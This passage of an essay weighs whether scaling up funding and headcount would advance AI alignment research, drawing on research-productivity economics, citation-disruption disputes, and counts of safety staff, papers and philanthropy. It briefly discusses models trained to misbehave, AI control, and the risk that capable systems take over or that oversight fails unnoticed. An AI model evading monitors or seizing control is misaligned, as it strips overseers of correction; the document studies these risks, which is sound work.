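Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's alignment staff, agreed with the sceptics in 2023 that hardly anybody was working directly on the core problem, but he took this as a reason for a much larger effort. He wrote that the whole field's effort until then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence that the problem was too hard. He wanted something like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID vaccines.

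Aschenbrenner sees the core problem as supervising a system that is better than people at the task it is doing. Suppose such a system proposes a complicated business plan that includes a lot of code, and the owner wants to know whether the plan breaks any laws. People can't work through it all, and they can't simply trust the system's own answer.

He thought progress would come from experiment, since nearly all progress in deep learning had come that way, often through crude tricks and intuition. He was sceptical of both abstract theory and attempts to work out in detail how neural networks operate. He preferred that researchers first think about which techniques might still work on systems more capable than people, and then test those techniques on current models. He cited an attempt to detect whether a model is being honest without using any human judgements of its answers. A technique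 like this might keep working after people can no longer judge the answers.

But deep learning could progress by crude tricks because researchers had a score. They could try a hundred changes, measure each one and keep those that helped. Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes that alignment has a similar score, which the sceptics deny. His first step, in which researchers choose experiments that resemble the hard case, partly answers their objection. However, Wentworth's model predicts that most researchers would skip that step because it produces nothing to show a funder.

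Woods and Ace want thousands more people to work on the problem, and suggest that one of them might be only a year away from the crucial insight. This is the argument about luck from the simple models, and it also requires other people to recognise the insight.

Supporters of growth have suggested many ways to spend the money. A forum post about alignment megaprojects suggests that a funder as rich as the American government could pay a basic income to everyone working only on alignment, move them all to one place with free housing, or set up a network of universities devoted to the subject. A much cheaper proposal is an office that checks researchers' results and turns them into formal mathematics, which otherwise takes months. The basic income would support Alice as well as Bob, because it doesn't depend on results. The office would help catch errors in the mathematics, but couldn't tell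 whether the mathematics addressed the right problem.

Charlie Steiner asked how to turn money into AI safety. One reader proposed giving each newcomer a different body of literature to search for useful ideas. This needs no textbook or senior supervisor, and a shared curriculum could do harm by making everyone think alike. A tournament would follow, in which one player makes a proposal, a second tries to break it, and a judge decides who won. The best proposals and the objections that are hardest to answer go through to the next round. The literature search would be easy to expand, but the tournament depends on judges who can tell when an objection is fatal. If they can't, it will select proposals for their persuasiveness.

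### Does incremental work count?

The selection argument matters much less if the easy problems are also useful. The dispute in the comments under *PSA* in June 2026 was about whether they are. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the vault report, called it a "huge mistake" to dismiss incremental work. He counted a few hundred people doing direct alignment work, including those who study how a model's training carries over to new situations, examine its internal workings, or deliberately try to provoke bad behavior.

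Christiano even suggested that better measurement and scientific understanding may be most of what the field needs. His example was "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the fault and test remedies. His opinion carries some weight because he was defending a competing use of the money, foundational work. He thinks most people undervalue this kind of work, which is done at the Alignment Research Center, the organization he has since returned to lead.

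Part of the dispute was about whether methods must work at any level of capability or only on the first superintelligent systems, which might then help align their successors. Others complained that *PSA* drew the line inconsistently, because it counted some work on debate as alignment even though debate too may fail for sufficiently capable systems. A funder who wants to pay only for "real" alignment research would have the same trouble drawing the line consistently.

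Two months later, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano guessed that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By this he means that nobody could get competitive work out of such a system without it taking over.

He is concerned because the methods may all fail together. Researchers who adjust training may find that every sufficiently capable model learns to do whatever earns reward, however they set the training up. Those who monitor models may eventually find that people can't recognise a malicious act even when someone points it out. Better detection would reveal these failures but wouldn't fix them.

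Trying more methods helps less when they share causes of failure. If three methods each had an independent 30% chance of failing, all three would fail about 3% of the time. If they all failed for the same reason, the chance would still be 30%, and a fourth method of the same type would not reduce it. Christiano therefore wants a small part of the field to look for fundamentally new methods, while the large majority works on scientific understanding.

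He also accepts a strong argument against his own project, which is that in the other 70–80% of cases, the existing methods could work in principle, but people might still lose control of AI by applying them badly. More staff would clearly help prevent that.

A more critical commenter on his post said that most current work consists of building training tasks only vaguely related to good behavior. As evidence, the commenter said that recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at similar rates in models from different companies, even though some companies had invested far more in alignment. If so, the extra investment has achieved little. But this was an impression, without figures, and companies also differ in how they use their models and how many incidents they find.

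### Relativity and reactors

Both sides in the June exchange used the history of science to argue about whether theory has to come first. The main example for theory was general relativity. Einstein proposed in 1907 that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration and published his field equations in 1915. He predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015.

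Relativity is a poor model for alignment, though, because Einstein had a way to check his answer. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and his theory explained the difference. His failed attempts also harmed nobody. One commenter added that relativity as a whole began with experiments that older physics could not explain.

The dispute about nuclear reactors is more useful. A commenter claimed that no developed theory existed when physicists built the Chicago Pile, the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Another objected that the physicists already knew what to measure and had invented control rods. The first commenter then corrected the claim, saying it applied to the experimental piles of 1939–1941.

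Even at that stage, physicists knew that splitting a uranium nucleus releases neutrons, and that a material such as carbon slows them down enough to split more uranium-235. The important quantity was the reproduction factor k, the average number of further splittings that each one causes. They could not calculate k from first principles, partly because it depended on traces of impurities. But they knew what it meant. After n rounds, the number of splittings per round has changed by a factor of

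kⁿ

If k is 0.99, the reaction falls to about 37% of its starting level after 100 rounds and has practically stopped after 1,000. If k is 1.01, it is 2.7 times as strong after 100 rounds and about 21,000 times as strong after 1,000. So two piles that look almost the same can behave very differently. Physicists could measure k in a pile too small to sustain a reaction and use the theory to predict what a larger one would do.

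In this case, the experimenters knew from theory which number to measure, and they found its value by experiment. Alignment researchers don't know of an equivalent of k, a quantity they could measure in today's models to find out when their methods will stop working. Finding one would be a gain in depth, and many teams could then share the work of measuring it.

Other examples support experimenting before a theory exists. Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained it, and steam engines were built about 100 years before thermodynamics was developed. But someone who doesn't know about germs might not think of boiling the can on the first try, and there might not be a second try with a superintelligent system.

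### How far today's lessons carry over

Most of these disagreements stem from different views on how much researchers can learn from current models about far more capable ones. The more they can learn, the more Bob's small results are worth.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that alignment becomes difficult once people can no longer read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was harmful, because researchers then can't find a fault, try a remedy and check again. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky is also concerned about losing the chance to correct mistakes. He thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but worries that the first attempt on a dangerously capable system has to succeed.

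The record so far gives optimists some support. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, says that basic methods of using AI to help supervise stronger AI have worked better than he expected. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes.

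Sceptics can accept all of this, because the evidence comes from systems that people can still check. The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team outlined a plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next, provided none takes over. A critic replied that nobody can reliably measure how close a system is to being able to take over, so the plan could seem to be working until the moment it failed.

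Even so, the two views predict different things. If lessons carry over, a remedy that researchers develop on one generation of models should work on the next with only small changes. Remedies that work on model organisms should also work on models that misbehave without being trained to. If lessons don't carry over, developers will have to keep replacing their remedies, and several methods may stop working at about the same level of capability.

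Researchers can look for such a breakdown early by having a weak supervisor oversee a stronger model on questions whose answers they know but keep hidden. Optimists should expect accuracy to fall slowly as the gap between the two widens, and sceptics should expect it to collapse at some point. The test only covers questions someone can already answer, so a good result would not fully reassure the sceptics.

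The claim about selection is easier to check. A funder could record which problem each new grantee starts on and look again two years later. If funding grew tenfold, supporters of growth would expect roughly ten times as many people to still be working on problems such as the vault. Wentworth would expect many more papers and better benchmark scores, but few extra people on the hard problems. The count would not show whether those who stayed were making progress.

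## What other sciences show about adding researchers

Alignment research is too young for us to know the long-term effects of growth on it. Many other sciences have grown enormously since 1945, and economists and sociologists have used their records to study what the added researchers achieved.

### The research production function

Economists usually describe research with one formula. If L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of existing knowledge, the new knowledge they produce each year is

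θ × L^λ × A^φ

where θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is lower, some newcomers repeat what others are doing, and output grows more slowly than headcount. At λ = 0.75, four times as many researchers produce 4^0.75, or about 2.8, times as much. At λ = 0.5, they produce only twice as much, so each person produces half as much as before.

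If the rate of progress rises by some factor, the wait for any given level of knowledge falls by the same factor. If a task takes a field 30 years, a field four times the size would take 10.6 years at λ = 0.75 and 15 years at λ = 0.5. Soares's test for whether research leads stack requires λ = 1. But the formula, like the exponential distribution, has no minimum time, so at λ = 0.5 a field a hundred times the size would finish in three years. The formula is therefore safer to use for doubling a field than for multiplying it by a hundred.

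The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier, as the Leyden jar helped Franklin. If φ is negative, people have already made the easy discoveries and each new one takes more work. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel.

In the version that won Paul Romer a Nobel Prize, φ is 1. A constant number of researchers keeps knowledge growing by the same percentage every year, and more researchers make it grow faster. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, points out that American data since the Second World War contradict this. The number of American researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s, but economic growth per person fell from about 2.5% a year in 1948–1973 to about 1.4% since 2000.

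### Chips, crops and medicine

National growth depends on much besides research, so in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues also looked at particular industries. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers. They then divided each industry's growth rate by that number to get its research productivity.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping this up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the economists worked, steady gains in corn and soybean yields took almost 24 times as many researchers, and steady gains in life expectancy almost 16 times as many. It also reports that research productivity at 15,000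 American companies fell by 9% a year.

It is easy to conclude from this that old discoveries get in the way of new ones, but the chip figures imply the opposite. Twenty doublings multiply the density of a chip by about a million. Suppose λ is 1 and density stands for the stock of knowledge. For density to keep doubling at the same pace, L × A^(φ−1) has to stay constant, which gives

18 × 1,000,000^(φ−1) = 1

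and φ is about 0.8. Existing knowledge made further advances much easier, though not by enough for a constant staff to keep doubling the total every two years.

The same figures also fit other values. If λ is 0.5, then 18 times the researchers amount to only 4.2 times the effort, and φ is about 0.9. Both versions fit the past equally well, but if a funder quadrupled the number of researchers tomorrow, output would quadruple with λ at 1 and only double with λ at 0.5. So the best-known evidence on research productivity provides little information about λ, the number a funder most needs.

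Whether falling research productivity matters for alignment depends on what the field has to produce. If it needs a fixed set of insights, the amount of knowledge it adds each year matters, and that amount can rise even while the percentage growth rate falls. If alignment is instead a craft that has to keep up with AI systems whose abilities grow exponentially, the growth rate matters, and funders might have to keep enlarging the field just to sustain the same rate, as chip makers did.

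Economists offer two main reasons why ideas might become harder to find. People make the easy discoveries first, and newcomers take longer to learn what is already known, which leaves them less time for discoveries of their own (the "burden of knowledge"). Some people instead blame badly run funding agencies and universities. Research can still be a good investment. Ritter cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal non-defence research adds roughly two to five dollars to the American economy over three decades.

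### When a field gets crowded

Growth might also change which ideas people notice. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans looked for this effect in about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. For each of 241 subjects, they measured how unequally citations were spread, how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed from year to year, and how many new papers ever reached the top 0.1%.

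In years when a subject produced more papers, citations went disproportionately to work that was already famous. The ranking of the most-cited papers changed less, and a new paper had a smaller chance of joining them. The few that did join them did not gather readers slowly.

Chu and Evans attribute this to overload, according to Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021). Scientists can't read everything, so they judge a new paper by how it relates to well-known ones. If too many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention and none catches on. Wentworth's worry about a flood of poor alignment research is similar, but overload would do harm even if every new paper were good.

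The data also fit a different explanation. In their supplement, Chu and Evans concede that small, new fields may try various approaches until they settle on a fruitful set of central works, which may then let them grow. Electricity followed this path after Franklin. If this explanation is right, a stable list of classics helps a field grow, and keeping the field small would not keep it open to new ideas.

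AI tools may narrow attention in a similar way. *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more, were cited more and led projects earlier in their careers. But as AI use spread, the range of topics scientists collectively covered shrank by 4.63%, and interaction between scientists fell by 22%. If the tools draw people towards the same questions, they raise each person's output while lowering λ.

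### Small teams and large teams

A field can grow by adding teams or by making its teams bigger. In a 2019 study, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans compared small and large teams using 65 million papers, patents and software products. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarises their finding that teams of three or fewer more often introduced ideas that disrupted a field, while larger teams more often developed already prominent ideas. The three researchers argued that science needs both small and large teams.

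Their evidence rests on a score called the disruption index, or CD index. It sorts later papers into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The score is

(F − B) / (F + B + R)

and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 30 later papers cite a paper, 20 of them without citing anything it built on, while another 70 cite only the older work. The score is (20 − 10)/100, or 0.1. A high score is meant to show that a paper made its predecessors unnecessary, and a negative one that people use it together with them.

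Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that large and small teams get different disruption scores mostly because larger teams cite more papers. When a paper has a longer reference list, later papers that cite it are more likely to also cite something on that list, which lowers its score. The average score falls steeply until a paper has about 30 references and then stays near zero.

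To correct for this, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single-author papers. The score then rose with team size. But deleting references itself raises the score, and the largest teams' papers lost the most references, so the deletions may have caused part of the reversal.

They also designed a new score that compares a paper with its references one at a time and averages the results. Larger teams were again more disruptive on this score, in all four scientific domains examined and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. The new score was also better at distinguishing Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs from ordinary work.

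Wu and two colleagues replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They give the example of a Nobel-winning 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that appears in extremely cold gases. Another group had just produced the first condensate, in rubidium, and this paper extended the discovery by reporting a much larger one in sodium. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one.

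This happens because a rarely cited reference can hardly produce a low score. If 1,000 papers cite the sodium paper and one of its references has only 100 citations, at most 100 papers can cite both, so the score against that reference is at least 0.8. Most reference lists contain many rarely cited papers, which pull the average up. The original index classed 107 of 511 Nobel papers as developing earlier work, but the new score is positive for 106 of those.

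Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists, which is a cleaner test than deleting references. Teams were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental papers, most clearly when they had ten or more members. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but it doesn't show that small teams disrupt more, because a group can produce more than its share of both strongly developmental and strongly disruptive papers, as Nobel winners do.

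A funder who accepts the 2019 result could still greatly expand alignment research by paying for many small teams. The result is a reason to be careful about merging them.

### Is science becoming less disruptive?

A larger dispute also involves this index. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated it for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, counting citations from each one's first five years. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) recounts that the average had dropped by around 90% over several decades. Because science grew so much in the same period, many readers took this as evidence that more researchers had brought fewer breakthroughs.

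In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues traced most of the drop to papers with no recorded references. For such a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. About 970,000 papers with that score were missing from the original charts because of a fault in the plotting software, but they still counted in the averages. Without them, the decline for papers nearly disappeared, and the decline for patents became much smaller.

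Most of these papers seem to lack references only because of database errors. When Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of them, 93 did contain references. Databases have improved, so the errors are more common among older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics used a poor-quality free database. A fifth of the entries they could check were not research, and the database included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Captain Underpants* books. The database behind the 2023 study contained 48 of the 100 papers that the critics had looked up, and it had recorded the references correctly for 45 of those 48.

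Park and colleagues then left out every paper without references, as the critics advise, and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They separately applied the critics' statistical model to their original data and found that the disruptiveness score fell by 0.082, about the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

The two sides disagree less about the numbers than it appears. A fall of 0.082 looks almost flat on a chart that runs from −1 to 1, but most papers' scores are so close together that a rise of that size would lift a middling paper to the 93rd percentile. *Nature* published the exchange in August 2026, and by then the critics had changed their title to say that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led their work, told VUB, his university in Brussels, that the correction does not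 show science becoming more groundbreaking either. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because the database behind the 2023 study is not open.

The disruption index has problems besides missing references. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, show that the index falls as the volume of research grows, even if the papers are no less original. The Economist reports that Petersen's group reanalysed the data and found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

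Against this, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, list 105 studies on the question and find them largely consistent in direction. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the list, and studies that use the same index share its faults. Studies that analyse the text of papers, or how often new firms displace old ones, are stronger support because they don't rely on citations.

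A larger field can have more successes even at a lower success rate, as with cancer trials, so a real decline in the average would not show that growth is futile. Something like this may have happened with patents. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) found in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, likewise describes breakthroughs as a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature. For a funder who needs one good idea, the total matters more than the average, provided that people can find the good idea among the rest.

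### Citations and conceptual progress

Citations are a particularly poor guide to depth, the kind of progress that Soares and Wentworth care about most, because people cite papers for many reasons. The blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a study of social science in which Newig and colleagues found that high disruption scores often came from old ideas under new names or from missing citations.

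Alignment has an example of the opposite error. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem is about the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021, so anyone who cites the theorem will probably cite the 2021 report too. The index would then class the theorem as routine development, even if it permanently changed what researchers try. The sodium condensate paper received a negative score for the same reason.

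Much of alignment's conceptual work also appeared as forum posts and web pages, which citation databases mostly leave out. And if the field drifts towards easy problems, as Wentworth fears, the people working on them will cite one another, so the drift would look like success in citation counts.

Specialists are wary too. In *Meta Morsels 3*, Curry (2026) relays advice from one of them, Larivière, to "run away from single numbers". If funders rewarded high disruption scores, researchers could raise theirs by citing fewer papers.

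### Newcomers and the cost of changing direction

Two studies of medical research look at how particular people responded to a change, which makes them more useful to a funder than long-run averages. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compares their subfields with similar ones whose leading figures lived.

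Azoulay and colleagues found that after a scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The additional papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited. Many came from people who had not worked in the subfield before.

So outsiders had useful ideas all along, but Azoulay and colleagues think they were reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. Even after a leader died, outsiders stayed away where the remaining insiders shared a settled set of ideas, knew one another well or controlled the resources. If alignment resembles these subfields, paying for more people will achieve less when the same few leads supervise the newcomers and review their grant applications. But Soares complains that alignment leads all go their own way, and a field without a dominant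 school has fewer barriers to outsiders.

Some of these outsiders may have been experienced scientists who were new to the field, as the physicists Wentworth would like to recruit would be. Physics World's *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (2026) reports evidence against the common belief that scientists become less innovative with age.

Attracting such people can be expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined which scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, invited proposals on topics it had chosen, and how far each topic was from their earlier work. Even a small change of direction took a lot of money. An early draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a change that Myers calls "qualitatively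 small" at four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

The change may not last, either. According to ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a summary of the draft, these grants led scientists to publish 16–24% more, but many went back to their old interests when the money ran out. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers warns that lasting changes of direction may cost more than funders expect. But his published paper finds that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

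In alignment, these costs would shift money towards incremental work. A machine-learning researcher can start measuring deception in language models with the skills and equipment they already have, but almost nobody has worked on anything close to the diamond vault problem. A funder who offers grants of the same size for both topics should expect many more applications for the first. Students may be cheaper to attract because they have no established topic to give up, but they need supervision.

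### A much smaller and younger field

Most of the fields in these studies are far larger than alignment, where Christiano counted a few hundred people doing direct work. Researchers in a small field with many untried approaches should duplicate less of each other's work, so alignment's λ may currently be closer to 1 than a crowded field's. Chu and Evans found their effect in fields that publish very many papers each year, and alignment could grow several times larger before it published as many. But alignment researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences already compete for attention within one of the largest literatures in science.

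A field's youth should also help, because fewer people have searched for the easy discoveries and a newcomer can learn the background in months. Park and colleagues cite several studies that found disruptiveness rising in young or fast-changing fields, including AI.

A field's age also makes it harder to tell whether small teams cause originality. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, which uses data from 1.5 million papers, describes the early stages of a typical field as the work of small teams of early-career researchers with diverse backgrounds. Alignment today fits that description fairly well. If new fields are both more original and made up of small teams, the originality may be due to the field's age rather than the size of its teams.

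Some differences between alignment and these fields don't favor expansion. To estimate λ and φ, economists need a measure of progress, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the weight of a harvest. For alignment, they could perhaps use benchmark scores for deception, but nobody has a comparable measure for the vault problem. Most of the fields studied also had an agreed framework by 1945, so the studies provide very little evidence about adding researchers before a field has one.

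The formula also assumes that knowledge only accumulates. This fits chip design, where gains in density last. But if the sceptics are right that today's alignment methods won't carry over to more capable systems, part of A disappears with each new generation of models, and some researchers are replacing lost knowledge. More people would help replace it, but the field would advance more slowly than its output suggests.

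## Counts and surveys of the alignment field

People have counted alignment's researchers, papers and funding, and have asked employers and researchers what is holding the field back. The field has no measure of progress equivalent to transistor density in computer chips.

### Counting people

Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed head counts. In 2022 he estimated that the equivalent of 300 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and another 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the figures at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. AI safety is broader than alignment, since it also covers misuse, security and tests of what AI systems can do.

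To get the technical figure, McAleese listed 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active. He looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at how many safety staff it had. The largest estimates are 50 for the UK AI Security Institute, 40 for Anthropic, 31 for the testing organisation METR and 30 for Google DeepMind.

Some of the apparent doubling since 2022 comes from better counting, because the new list includes organisations that already existed in 2022 but weren't on the old one. One reader noticed that each revision also raises the figures for earlier years, and calculated that the current count may be 50–100% too low, which would mean 900–1,200 technical staff. The non-technical list overcounts in places. In the 2022 discussion of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, five seemed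 a sensible figure for the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, because many of its fellows mainly worked elsewhere. The 2025 list has 25, but someone who works at the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of them were relevant.

McAleese also fitted a curve to his data and found that technical staff had grown by 21% a year. However, he assigned each organisation its 2025 staff numbers from the day it opened, so his data show 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010 and leave out growth within organisations. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the field, while the curve gives about 50. True growth was therefore probably faster than 21%. Another reader compared the 21% with growth of 30–40% a year among people who make AI more capable, but the estimate is too rough to show that safety is falling behind.

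The list mostly leaves out people at universities and companies who work on safety part-time or without calling it that. It includes only one technical group in China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025.

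When a reader called the numbers puny, McAleese replied that about 3,000 researchers were enough for the Human Genome Project. He also mentioned two extremes, 400,000 people for the Apollo programme and one for the law of gravitation. The genome project could be divided among some 20 centres because everyone knew what a finished sequence would look like. It is therefore a good guide to how many people could test language models for deception, but a poor one for the vault problem.

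McAleese's table also gives a rough count of people working on theory. He classes four active groups as "agent foundations" or "theoretical" research, and together they have 12 staff, or 2% of the technical total. The figure would have been 22 before 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed its technical programme and turned to advocacy. By this count, theory shrank by almost half while the field grew. The count is crude because it misses theorists inside larger organisations and some independent researchers, including Wentworth. The fall also came from one institute's change of strategy, so it is hardly evidence for the gradual drift Wentworth describes.

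### Counting papers

A separate count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Its makers gave a language model the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019. The model put each paper into one of four classes:

- safety, in the sense of misaligned or dangerous advanced AI
- truthfulness, reliability and explanation
- ethics and fairness
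- general capabilities

It then sorted the safety papers into 17 topics. The figures for 2026 don't include NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

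The growth of the conferences explains little of the rise. If safety had kept its 2019 share of papers, there would have been about 41 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744. Changes in vocabulary may explain some of the rise. The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so the same work could move from one class to another if a researcher began to describe it as alignment. The researchers who made the count accept that the boundaries between classes are fuzzy.

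Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's technical head count only doubled. The main reason seems to be that most of the new authors work outside the organisations on his list. For the paper count, a full-text search for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders found at least one link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 retrievable papers from 2026. The count's own estimate is that the search missed about a tenth of such links, too few to change the result much. Replying to a forum question, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese had guessed that safety research had grown faster in universities than in the new organisations.

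Machine-learning researchers have moved into safety in large numbers, perhaps because language models became their main subject and misbehaving models are an obvious thing to study. The field can therefore grow in breadth without its dedicated funders paying for most of the growth. A funder who pays for another fifty people to do similar work adds to a much larger supply than you would expect from the head count.

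The papers are spread unevenly across topics. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has 657 papers, alignment training methods have 457, and agent foundations has 27. Control, which means keeping a possibly misaligned system from doing harm, has only 9, and model organisms have 5. Safety organisations do a good deal of work on these last two topics and publish much of it as reports and web posts, so the low counts don't prove neglect.

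A high count of conference papers doesn't prove progress either. The count includes both a paper that proposes a flawed method and the paper that refutes it, but leaves out "Eliciting Latent Knowledge," the 2021 report on the diamond vault, because it never appeared at a conference.

### A handful of groups or a few hundred people

The counts in the June 2026 dispute over how many people work on alignment differ mostly because the definitions differ. *PSA* lists everyone its authors knew of: the Alignment Research Center, probably a new group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered individuals at universities or on their own. It leaves out tests of dangerous capabilities, risk assessment, control, policy and most research on current models, which it treats as indirect. A later note explains that the list was meant to cover work that "unarguably" tries to align superintelligent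 AI. That standard excludes any project if someone can make a case that it doesn't qualify.

Christiano's estimate of a few hundred people roughly fits McAleese's table, which lists 604 active technical staff. Of these, 137 belong to groups that McAleese classes under evaluations, security, control or forecasting, and another 48 work for three organisations that mainly train or host other researchers. Excluding both sets of staff leaves about 420.

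| People included | Number |
|---|---|
| All staff on McAleese's 2025 lists | about 1,100 |
| Technical staff | 604 |
| Technical staff, without the groups named above | about 420 |
| People doing direct alignment work, in Christiano's estimate | a few hundred |
| Staff of groups that McAleese classes as theory or agent foundations | 12 |
| Groups named in *PSA* | three, plus scattered individuals |

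A single decision about whom to include can change the count substantially. One critic asked why the count included the Alignment Research Center, whose project is an ambitious kind of interpretability, but left out the people who build on existing interpretability methods. The groups McAleese classifies under interpretability have 122 staff, although this includes everyone he counted at Anthropic. The same critic said that companies learn a lot about supervision from making their commercial models more honest but don't publish it, so outsiders can't count that work under any definition.

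The choice matters for judging whether funding leads to deeper research. Twelve more theorists would double the size of the theory groups but raise the total number of technical researchers by only 2%, far less than the error in the count.

### Money, and the people who give it away

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In 2025 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Total philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 was less than $5 billion, by 80,000 Hours' best guess. These sums include policy work and training programmes as well as research, but exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

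Money has grown much faster than staff. Philanthropic giving rose at least 44-fold between 2017 and 2025, whereas growth of 21% a year would have multiplied technical staff by 4.6. The comparison is rough, because the early head counts are too high and some of the money pays for policy staff, computing power and better salaries. But even if technical staff had grown tenfold, well above McAleese's curve, giving per technical staff member would have more than quadrupled. This is the clearest sign in the counts that money doesn't turn into researchers at a constant rate.

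Much more funding may be coming. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year, to all causes, once both companies are listed. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $40 billion a year. Anthropic listed in November. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If 1% of Ransohoff's estimate went to AI safety, that would be $370 million to $1 billion a year, and the upper end would roughly match Coefficient's plans for 2026.

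Funders worry about relying on money tied to AI companies. Austin Chen drew up a list of questions for a strategy meeting in October and later published it, with other people's comments, as *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). The first question is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person passed on an AI model's answer of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's older donors also have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash could hit most sources of funding together. Another person commented that the money might matter less in that case, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. That is some comfort for the field as a whole, but not for long conceptual projects, which need people to stay on one problem for many years. Stan also points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies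 now depends on how much those companies are worth.

A more immediate limit may be the number of people who can spend the money well. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient says that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that this money would otherwise usually go unspent for another year. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks the field needs dozens more grantmakers. The organization gets most of its funding from Coefficient, and its guide is meant to recruit grantmakers, but it says other large funders report the same shortage.

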